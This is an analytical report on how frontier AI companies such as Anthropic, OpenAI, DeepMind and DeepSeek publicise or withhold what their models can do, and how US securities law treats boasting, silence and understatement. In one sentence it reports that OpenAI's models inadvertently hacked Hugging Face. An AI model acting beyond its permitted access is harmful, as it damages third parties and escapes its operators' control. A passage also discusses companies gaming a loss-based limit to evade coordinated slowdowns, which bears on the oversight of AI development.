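The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. A much better model could explain the rise, but so could more searching. Anthropic was giving away a great deal of computing at the time, and an older model might have produced the May increase if organisations had searched 3.6 times as hard.

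Epoch also cites the maintainers of curl, a widely used code library. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the maintainers' leader saw "no evidence" that it did better than earlier tools. Since those tools had already checked curl thoroughly, there may have been little left for any model to find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. Epoch concluded that the jump in the ability to exploit flaws was real. It considered the practical gain in finding flaws unclear, and thought it probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

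### On general sale after nine weeks

By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced the addition of about 150 organisations and predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It said that a general release would need very strong safeguards, which Anthropic and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop".

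A week later Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release". Separate AI systems screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they detected one, an older and weaker model answered instead, which happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

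Anthropic can hardly have built and tested these safeguards in seven days. It later said that testers had spent thousands of hours on them in the weeks before the launch. On 2 June it may have meant only that the safeguards were not ready, but anyone who took "yet to develop" literally would have expected a much later release. Intentionally or not, the statement understated Anthropic's progress.

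Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both new models for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, known flaws, and that other models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same.

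In April Anthropic stressed how far its model surpassed earlier ones, but in June it stressed how ordinary the demonstrated abilities were. Both statements can be true, because the first was about an unrestricted model and the second was about one narrow trick. But by June Anthropic had a strong reason to make the danger look small. The government's letter gave no details, so outsiders can't tell whether the April warning made officials quicker to act.

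### The louder company in September

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and they had swapped roles. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that OpenAI rated its forthcoming Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity, would at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, and warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic released updated models that would interrupt medical and biology questions 85 percent less often, and interruptions over cybersecurity would fall by roughly 60 percent for some users.

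Anthropic was then perhaps a week from publishing its prospectus, while OpenAI was at an earlier stage. If alarm were mainly a way to sell shares, Anthropic should have sounded more alarmed than OpenAI. But some of its customers were tired of refusals, and a company about to show investors its sales has good reason to please customers.

OpenAI had a more immediate reason for caution. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, and that in August OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this. After this incident, a company that said nothing about hacking would look careless.

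Not all of Anthropic's staff kept to the commercial tone. In the same month, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), said publicly that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argues that talk of danger had long done Anthropic little harm and helped its brand. But it doubts that Hubinger's remark was a stunt, because no bank selling the company's shares would want such a headline weeks before meeting investors. That seems right, though some of the company's earlier warnings could still have been stunts.

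### A discovery without its methods

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the findings did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers and were not "an immediate threat to the public".

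The companies' joint statement was meant to calm people down. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how, the week before, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and cybersecurity agency, urged organisations to replace their encryption at once, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse was imminent.

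The private conversations seem to have been more alarming. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. If this account is right, Anthropic and OpenAI left the possibility of cracking encryption out of their public statement, though an advertiser would have put it first.

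### Four ways to tell them apart

A warning is easier to believe if the company gives up revenue for it, outsiders can check the evidence, the claim later proves true, and the company uses the same words when it is not raising money.

| Case | Revenue given up | What outsiders could check | Whether the claim held | Money being raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | None, as OpenAI was not selling it | Samples and a small model at once, the full model after nine months | The fluency was real; no strong evidence of misuse by November | Microsoft invested five months later |
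| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Up to nine weeks of general sales | Repaired flaws, hashes, government tests | Yes for exploiting flaws, unclear for finding them | Draft S-1 submitted eight weeks later |
| Astra, September 2026 | Some sales to security customers | Little before the release | The Hugging Face incident makes it plausible | OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion |
| Cryptography, December 2026 | None directly | Nothing in public | Not yet known | OpenAI was still raising money; Anthropic had just listed |

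Anthropic may have gained more from its warning than it gave up in revenue, which weakens what ought to be the most convincing sign that the warning was sincere. In April its sales were running at $30 billion a year, according to Nolan. If selling Mythos Preview to everybody would have added 10 percent, an invented figure, holding it back for nine weeks cost about $520 million. Anthropic's valuation rose by $585 billion between February and early June. If the warning caused even a thousandth of that rise, it added $585 million, more than the lost sales.

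Whaling's suspicion about chips weakens this test further, since a company gives up nothing by turning away customers it lacked the chips to serve. Anthropic's plans for Fable 5 lend him some support. The company included the model in its subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay extra until Anthropic had enough capacity. The $100 million of free use for Glasswing partners was also a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, equal to about 29 hours of sales at April's rate.

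Evidence that outsiders can check shows whether a claim is true, but a true claim may still be an advertisement. In security, the most convincing evidence is also the most useful to attackers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) gave details of two attacks that affected no systems in use. One was on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other was on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher.

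The HAWK attack is easy to verify, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog. Anyone can run the code for a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES attack only makes an existing kind of attack faster, so experts have to examine the argument to verify it. In December the companies released neither kind of evidence. A responsible company would publish harmless attacks and withhold harmful ones, but a company that was bluffing about the harmful ones would look the same.

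The public got some indirect evidence in December. The NSA had seen private reports and acted on them, and both companies moved up their plans to replace their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. A company would be unlikely to rush such expensive work just for publicity.

Waiting to see whether a claim holds has a different weakness, because a good warning can prevent the harm it predicts. If Glasswing's partners repair their flaws before attackers find them, the warning will look exaggerated. GPT-2 is a clearer case, since the full model was available and misuse still had not shown up by November 2019. Even that result shows only that OpenAI worried too much or too early, not that it was pretending.

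The fourth test is hard to apply because OpenAI and Anthropic have rarely gone long without raising money. Some of the people involved have been consistent. Jack Clark defended the staged release of GPT-2 when he and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, and both were at Anthropic when it restricted Mythos Preview. They probably believe what they say about dangerous models, but their employer needed investors both times.

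The private reports about cryptography come closest to a warning with no money at stake. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government about their progress, and VandeHei reports that the conversations stayed secret for months after they began in the summer. A secret report may impress officials, but it cannot attract investors who never hear of it, and Google pays for its AI from its own profits. Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares in November without publicly mentioning the cryptographic weaknesses. It probably already knew about them, but this can't be confirmed because the companies refuse to publish the dates.

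## Have frontier companies hidden or played down what they had?

Until December, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their cryptographic findings from the public but did not deny having any. There have been many other cases of withholding since 2022. What a company withholds can suggest why. A company that fears rivals will copy its work can hide its methods and still publicize its results, but if it fears that the results alone will prompt rivals to pursue the same goal, it has to hide those too.

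### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, about half a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but did not release it. *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay the company published in March 2023, explains that Anthropic chose to use the model for safety research first. Anthropic also generally did not publish work on making models more capable, "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and tried to be careful even about demonstrating such work. It began offering Claude to others once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

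Anthropic's case is the closest to the fear in Ding's model that a visible lead will make others hurry. But Anthropic said it worried that faster progress would be dangerous for everyone, whereas the laboratory in Ding's model also worries about losing its lead. Either worry would be a reason to stay silent, and so would a shortage of chips and staff, which a company about a year old may well have had. Anthropic published its explanation only days before it launched Claude, so the explanation is weak evidence of what mattered most in 2022.

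Anthropic was also not completely silent. In April 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so specialists knew that the company could build a chatbot of this kind. And although Anthropic was cautious in public, it was bold with investors. In April 2023 TechCrunch quoted a leaked pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would "be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

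### Showing the results and hiding the methods

OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023 with a long technical report. The report highlighted the model's exam results, including a score in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, but left out its size, training data, training methods and the amount of computing used. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for the omissions. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition. His account is more convincing than the report's because a company would rather give safety as its reason.

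OpenAI also considered whether releasing GPT-4 might provoke rivals. It finished training the model in August 2022 and held it back for about seven months. The safety document it published with the model describes "acceleration risk", the danger that a release will set off a race in which safety standards fall. OpenAI had asked expert forecasters how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect this risk, and they predicted that either waiting another six months or launching more quietly than it had with GPT-3 would reduce it.

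This is the clearest written evidence that a frontier company has studied keeping quiet as a way to slow its rivals. The forecasters recommended less publicity, which is at most a form of withholding, and OpenAI published their advice. OpenAI doubted the advice would work, because its recent launches suggested that a quiet announcement makes little difference once people can try a new capability themselves. It did not wait the extra six months.

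Google DeepMind used to publish much more freely. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that DeepMind had tightened its rules. It now held back generative AI papers it considered strategic for six months, and researchers had to persuade more colleagues before they could publish. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today.

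The researchers also said that DeepMind had become reluctant to publish work that made Gemini, its own model, look worse than competitors' models. Its rules therefore kept useful methods from rivals and embarrassing results from customers. Google was advertising Gemini's test scores at the same time, so fear that rivals would copy its methods explains the delayed papers much better than a wish to look weak.

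### Model 2

In March 2026 a leak revealed a model that Anthropic had been withholding and later announced as Mythos Preview. The company did not play the model down when a reporter asked about it. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it was "a step change and the most capable we've built to date".

Anthropic disclosed the next such model in its own risk report in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company was using an unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work (multi-step tasks that a model carries out by itself). Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks than Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it never intends to sell.

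Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depends on the test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Mowshowitz puts that lead at about a month of progress, while dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, reads a similar gap from a chart as about three weeks. Mowshowitz also reports results from a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, on which Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent.

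Anthropic summed up these results as "somewhat more capable". Mowshowitz suspects that the index is too low, because Anthropic may not have bothered to give an internal tool every general skill. If so, "somewhat" may be too modest. But the research test is weak evidence for that. The older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8 percent on it, 4.5 points more than its successor, so part of Model 2's gain may be noise. Anthropic also admitted that its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements in its models. It may therefore not know how good its model is, and a cautious description may be the most accurate one it can give.

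Mowshowitz lists several good reasons why Anthropic might keep Model 2 inside the company: it might be specialised for internal work, it might be too dangerous to release, or Anthropic might worry that it would speed up others' work. Anthropic's account supports the first. The last is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's decision to disclose the model's existence to every rival in a 186-page public report. But Anthropic's own safety policy calls for these reports, so it could not easily have avoided mentioning the model.

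In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that it removed some text because it would make misuse easier, and some because it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Its technical staff and some outside reviewers can read the full version, and it asks the reviewers whether the cuts are appropriate. The public can't tell which reason applies to each cut.

### Nine months of private progress

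OpenAI kept a different kind of secret by not publishing its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Before a company turns the raw model into a product, loss is one of the best signs of how good that product will be. Weights & Biases recounts in an article about GPT-4.5 that OpenAI's researchers had said publicly that they relied on loss more than on benchmarks.

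On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on OpenAI's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). GPT-4o, from 2024, had a loss of 0.904, and GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model on sale, had 0.761. An unreleased model from November had reached 0.732. If these are natural logarithms per token, as is usual, GPT-4o gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 40 percent, Astra about 47 percent and the unreleased model 48 percent.

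Two days later METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster. OpenAI must have noticed well before the end of the summer. The trend stayed private for nine months, counting from February.

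Many outsiders had believed that pretraining had stalled. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the record because a closed laboratory had at last released information showing that they were wrong. But they had been roughly right about OpenAI for a long time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The models improved in those years mainly because of what OpenAI did after pretraining them.

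Keeping the record secret therefore hid a weakness at first and a strength later. In 2025 it would have shown investors that OpenAI's pretraining was making no progress, so OpenAI had an obvious reason to keep it private. By the summer of 2026 it would have impressed investors and might have alarmed rivals. When Pachocki finally published it, the figures looked excellent and OpenAI was still raising money.

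Pachocki admits that the record "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but argues that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighs this drawback. He wants each company to adopt common limits, based partly on loss, and to promise not to pass a limit until it is better able to understand and monitor what its models do. That is a serious reason to publish, and his admission confirms that OpenAI considers what rivals will learn. It doesn't show whether OpenAI had feared that rivals would speed up, or only that they would know more when setting prices or hiring OpenAI's staff.

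### How much did the silence hide?

Frontier companies have probably hidden or played down less than METR's figure suggests. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the jump fits what people in the field already knew. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and around March 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, publicly described a model called Spud as two years of research coming to fruition. Anyone who believed him would have expected a break in the trend at about that time. Mowshowitz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

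Loss is also a poor guide to what a finished model can do. OpenAI's o3 had a loss of 0.902, almost the same as GPT-4o's, yet it scored 149 on AECI and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. These figures come from Anthropic's analysis, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The article adds that METR found no comparable acceleration in general capability. Outsiders who judged OpenAI by its products were therefore less badly informed than those who guessed at its pretraining.

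The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of posts begun in 2024, finds that Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025, and that public benchmark scores are enough to show it. OpenAI had a similar speed-up in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before they answer. A company can hide the methods behind a speed-up for much longer than the speed-up itself.

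At the launch of GPT-5.5 earlier in 2026, Pachocki told reporters that AI progress had been "surprisingly slow", according to Tokenfeed, a jokey AI news site. This looks like understatement, because his company's private figures were improving faster than ever, but it was accurate by the measure he cares about most. The record he later published gives GPT-5.5 about the same loss as GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. He also went on to promise "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", which nobody trying to keep rivals calm would say.

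### Anthropic answers with its own figures

Anthropic published its own record twelve days after OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that laboratories rarely share such data and says that he is "responding in kind". His figures cannot be compared with OpenAI's because they come from different text, but they follow a similar pattern. Three successive Claude models from mid-2024 to early 2025 all had a loss of 0.279. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Fable 5.2, the best model on sale, reached 0.237.

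Kaplan also revealed three unreleased models.

| Anthropic model | Status | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Unreleased | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| September 2026 | Unreleased | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | Released | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| November 2026 | Unreleased | 0.225 | 186.3 |

By September, Anthropic had an unreleased model that was better than the best one it was selling in December. It began trading on the stock market on 19 November and published this record on 4 December. A company that wanted only the highest price for its shares would have published the record before listing. Anthropic may therefore have been willing to risk a lower price to keep its progress private. However, companies and their lawyers are wary of any publicity during a share sale, and Kaplan was replying to a post that came out only after the listing.

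On the same day another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, wrote that people often overestimate how much computing Anthropic uses to build its models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and many took far less. Anthropic had let outsiders keep overestimating. This made its models look expensive to match, which could discourage rivals, and hid how efficient its methods had become.

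Some American laws use 10^26 operations as a threshold for treating a model as frontier AI, so a company below it might prefer not to discuss the subject. Anthropic had been asking lawmakers since June to lower the threshold to 10^25, so it doesn't seem to have been using the threshold to escape attention.

So far, rivals don't seem to have responded to the two records by rushing to catch up. On 30 November, eight days after OpenAI published, Anthropic's chief executive said the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. But Anthropic had little reason to think it was behind, because GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on AECI, three points below Fable 5.2, although Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public versions. The reaction of a company that learned it was well behind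 would be more informative.

### A number that is easy to make worse

Publishing loss could also give companies a new reason to understate what they have. If they agree to stop at a certain loss, a company close to that limit will want its loss to look higher. Kaplan warns that this would be easy. As 机器之心 explains his argument, a company could change how quickly the updates to the model shrink towards the end of training, add a second training goal, or test the model on text laid out differently from the text it learned from. Each could raise the measured loss without making the finished product worse.

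Looking weak on loss would also cost a company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a low loss. A company could look weak on a broad test of ability only by selling a worse product or lying about its scores, and auditors could catch that lie more easily. Kaplan therefore wants companies to track the abilities of finished models as well, and to give independent evaluators the same access as employees to test unreleased models.

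The economics of coordinated slowdowns also suggests that a leading company could gain by understating its progress. In one arrangement Fudenberg and Koh analyse, the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what is safe and waits while the company behind it develops at full speed until it catches up. They assume that companies can see who is ahead, though only after a delay. If companies couldn't see this, a leader could pretend to be behind and continue developing. No company is yet known to have done this, but until now none has had a limit to stay under.

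### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a low and widely disputed figure for the cost of training its V3 model. In the model's technical report, DeepSeek wrote that training had taken 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It stated explicitly that this covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments.

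A month later DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on V3, became famous, and many people repeated the figure as the cost of the whole project. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value. The research firm SemiAnalysis then estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. The two figures are compatible because the first covers the rent for a single training run, while the second is the price of servers used for many jobs over several years. Dario Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so on a like-for-like basis DeepSeek's saving was large but far less than a factor of a thousand.

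DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure made the company look stronger, since a good model is more impressive if it was cheap, and it was far more likely to alarm American rivals than to calm them. The figure may have understated DeepSeek's resources. US export controls limited which chips Chinese companies could buy, so a company with more or better chips than the rules allowed would have reason to keep quiet about them. Some American executives claimed that DeepSeek had such chips, but they did not prove it. DeepSeek did withhold that it owned some of Nvidia's A100 chips and had used them in early experiments, which it acknowledged in September 2025 in material published with a paper in *Nature*. The $5.6 million figure was accurate, and its main exclusion was stated next to it. Most of the exaggeration came from people who repeated the figure without the exclusion.

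### Chinese companies that say they are behind

Some Chinese AI leaders have openly said they are behind. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said the gap with the United States might be widening, Bloomberg reported. Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was a less than 20 percent chance that any Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years.

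The speakers may have been partly motivated by modesty, since they had little to lose by being gracious about foreign competitors in front of colleagues. They may also have had a strategic motive, as a company that looks weak might hope for more help from Beijing or less attention from Washington. But a wish for less attention from Washington fits badly with what they said. Lin said that American companies could devote enormous amounts of computing to research, while his own used most of what it had just to serve customers. That gives American officials evidence that their export controls are working, and so a reason to keep them.

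The best explanation for what Tang said is that it was accurate. Zhipu had sold shares to the public that same week, so he had a strong financial reason to say the opposite. The shortage of chips was already publicly known. DeepSeek had also recently made a similar admission. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, it said that the model knew less about the world than the leading American models because DeepSeek had trained it with less computing. Anyone can test for that gap in knowledge by asking the models the same questions.

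### Which motive, and how many lies?

The table sorts the main cases of withholding by motive. "Stated" means the company, or someone who worked there, gave that motive. "Possible" means the motive fits the facts but no direct evidence supports it.

| What the company kept back | Copying or theft | Safety | Cost of serving | Product timing | Not provoking rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first Claude, 2022 | Possible | Stated | Possible | Possible | Stated, as a danger to everyone |
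| GPT-4's methods, 2023 | Stated, and the stronger reason | Stated | – | – | Possible |
| DeepMind's papers, 2025 | Stated by researchers | – | – | Possible | – |
| Model 2, 2026 | Possible | Possible | Possible | Stated: it was never meant as a product | Possible |
| Parts of Anthropic's risk reports, 2026 | Stated | Stated | – | – | Possible |
| OpenAI's loss record, 2026 | Possible | – | – | Possible | Partly stated |

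Fear of copying is the best-supported motive, because Sutskever and the DeepMind researchers described it when they could have given a nobler reason. Companies have also said they wished to avoid provoking rivals, but mostly in combination with other motives. No internal document in these cases settles the matter. The closest is Sutskever's 2016 email about becoming less open, but it was about sharing science, which concerns copying and misuse.

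None of these cases shows a frontier company falsely claiming weakness to slow its rivals. Two statements come close. Pachocki's "surprisingly slow" remark was defensible, and he also promised huge gains. Anthropic's remark in June about safeguards it had "yet to develop" did understate its progress, but there is no sign that it was aimed at rivals.

Finding zero cases is less reassuring than it seems, because understatement is hard to detect. Outsiders find out about overclaiming when a product disappoints them, but a company that plays down a model and later releases a better one seems to have made quick progress. To prove that the company had lied, someone would need a dated statement about its best model and a dated record of what it had at the time. Until November 2026, outsiders almost never had such a record. Kaplan has now given dates and scores for three internal models, so anyone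 can compare them with what Anthropic's executives were saying in August and September.

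## What does US securities law punish: boasting, silence or playing down?

Kaplan's dated scores could also matter in court, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the months they cover. If an executive had told investors in September that the company had nothing better than the models on sale, the scores would help prove that statement false. Proving fraud would take more evidence, and it would be much harder to challenge the company for staying silent than for lying.

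The main US rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942. It forbids "any untrue statement of a material fact" in connection with buying or selling shares and other securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule also forbids leaving out a material fact if doing so makes other statements misleading. It applies whether the falsehood makes a company look better or worse than it is.

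Private companies must obey the rule too. The statute behind it covers securities listed on an exchange and "any security not so registered", so an OpenAI executive who lies to a prospective investor can break the same law as a Google executive who lies to stock market investors. The SEC can sue over a violation, federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and investors who bought or sold can claim damages.

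### Silence, lies and half-truths

The Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) explains how far securities law lets a company stay silent. Macquarie owned terminals that stored a fuel oil typically containing about 3 percent sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency capped the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5 percent, starting in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for the oil was declining, and its shares fell about 41 percent.

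A shareholder, Moab Partners, argued that Macquarie had a duty to speak under Item 303, an SEC rule that requires listed companies to describe known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their sales or income. The Court ruled unanimously that breaking Item 303 is not enough for a shareholder to win under the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with false and misleading statements. The shareholder must point to a company statement that the omission made misleading.

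Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that he had dessert. A half-truth is accurate in itself but misleading because of what it leaves out. An AI company that never mentions its unreleased model is like the child who says nothing. If it describes its progress to investors but covers only the models on sale, it may be telling a half-truth.

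Item 303 covers favourable trends as well as unfavourable ones. A listed company that expects a secret model to raise its sales substantially may therefore have to describe the trend, though not necessarily the model. Shareholders can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) if the company simply says nothing, but the SEC can still enforce its reporting rules. The Supreme Court left open whether a pure omission could violate the parts of Rule 10b-5 that forbid fraudulent schemes.

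Other duties to speak are narrow. A listed company must report certain events within four business days, such as a bankruptcy or the departure of its chief executive, but training a better model is not one of them. Nasdaq, where Anthropic trades, requires prompt disclosure of material news, but lets a company wait if it can keep the news confidential and publishing would harm a legitimate business aim. Protecting a research lead could well be such an aim. Once rumours start moving the share price, the news no longer counts as confidential and the exchange can press the company to speak.

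### What counts as a material falsehood

Many AI laboratory results are promising but uncertain. Courts decide whether such news is material by weighing both how likely the event is and how much it would matter to the company. The Supreme Court adopted this test in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a case about merger talks.

Suppose a new training method has a 20 percent chance of adding $300 billion to the value of a company worth $1 trillion. The expected gain is $60 billion, or 6 percent of the company's value, and investors would clearly want to know about it. A 1 percent chance of the same gain would be worth 0.3 percent, and whether that is material would be open to dispute. Courts have no fixed cut-off, and they don't simply multiply the probability by the gain. But the size of the company matters, so a discovery that is material at Anthropic may not be material at Google, which could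 hide it with less legal risk.

Lawyers call claims that are too vague to be material "puffery". In 2009 an appeals court ruled that JPMorgan's claim to "set the standard" for integrity was puffery, because almost every bank says something similar and no investor would take it seriously. "Our most exciting model yet" is probably puffery too, but "It finishes a week's work unaided" is not, because someone can test it.

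Securities law gives opinions some protection. In a 2015 case, the pharmacy company Omnicare had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued over alleged kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can still mislead if the speaker omits facts about its basis, such as contrary advice from the company's lawyers. An AI executive who says "we believe we are ahead" is safe if the company has made an honest comparison. The words "we believe" don't protect an executive who knows that the company's own tests ranked a rival first.

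Predictions by some companies get more protection. A 1995 law shields forward-looking statements from investors' suits if the company labels them as such and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, investors must prove that the speaker knew the prediction was false. The law covers only companies that already file public reports, and it excludes statements made in connection with a first public offering. OpenAI therefore cannot yet rely on it for the goals Altman published in June, though older court decisions give some protection to predictions with specific warnings. It would also be very hard to prove those goals fraudulent, since Altman may sincerely expect to reach them.

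The speaker's state of mind is often the hardest thing to prove. Since the late 1970s the Supreme Court has required proof under Rule 10b-5 that the speaker meant to deceive, so an honest mistake is not fraud. Most courts also accept recklessness, meaning that the speaker ignored an obvious danger of misleading people. Kevin Weil's claim about the Erdős problems was false and specific, but it looked careless, and it would have been hard to show that investors relied on it.

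### Why a prospectus is more dangerous than a podcast

A company selling shares to the public has to be more careful about what it writes in its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a material falsehood in it without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. They can also sue if the company left out a material fact that the rules required it to state, so the pure silence that *Macquarie* protects elsewhere can lead to liability here. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company has almost no defence except that the falsehood did not cause the loss.

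This stricter law mainly punishes boasting. A buyer's damages are roughly the price paid, up to the offering price, minus what the shares are worth when the buyer sues or sells. Suppose an AI company sold shares at $83, Anthropic's offering price, and they fell to $60 because a false claim in its prospectus came to light. Each buyer could claim $23 a share. If the company had sold as many shares as Anthropic did, the total could reach about $22.5 billion, provided buyers could trace all the shares to that offering.

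If the prospectus had instead played down the company's technology and the shares had risen to $110 when the truth came out, the buyers would have made $27 a share and had no damages to claim. The company's earlier owners would have lost money by selling part of it too cheaply, but Section 11 would not compensate them.

Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 has the same bias. It lets the SEC punish even careless falsehoods, but only when someone is offering or selling securities, so it doesn't cover a company that talks its shares down in order to buy them.

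### False claims about AI

Every well-known case so far about false AI claims has involved boasting. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said it fed clients' data into software that predicted which companies were about to succeed, but it had not done so. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The firms paid a combined $400,000, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Both cases relied on rules for investment advisers, so they are better evidence that the SEC cares about false AI claims than of how it would treat an AI developer.

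Presto, a listed restaurant technology company, is a closer comparison. It told investors its AI could take drive-through orders without human help. In January 2025 the SEC found that the great majority of orders had needed a person to step in, and that another company had supplied the technology in the first systems. Presto settled without paying a fine.

Founders of private start-ups can face fraud charges over claims about their AI. Nate, which offered an app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any shopping website, raised more than $42 million. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud, alleging that the app's true automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines were secretly completing the purchases. The SEC sued him too. A private company may have no share price to collapse when the truth comes out, but a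 lie can still lead people to invest in it.

Apple's shareholders brought a more ambitious suit in June 2025. A year earlier Apple had presented a much more capable version of Siri, its voice assistant, and in March 2025 it postponed the main features. The shareholders allege that Apple had no working prototype when it promoted them. Because the suit concerns promised features, it tests how much a company must know about its progress before it announces a date. A frontier AI company that promises an automated researcher by a certain month could face a similar argument if its staff already knew the date was impossible.

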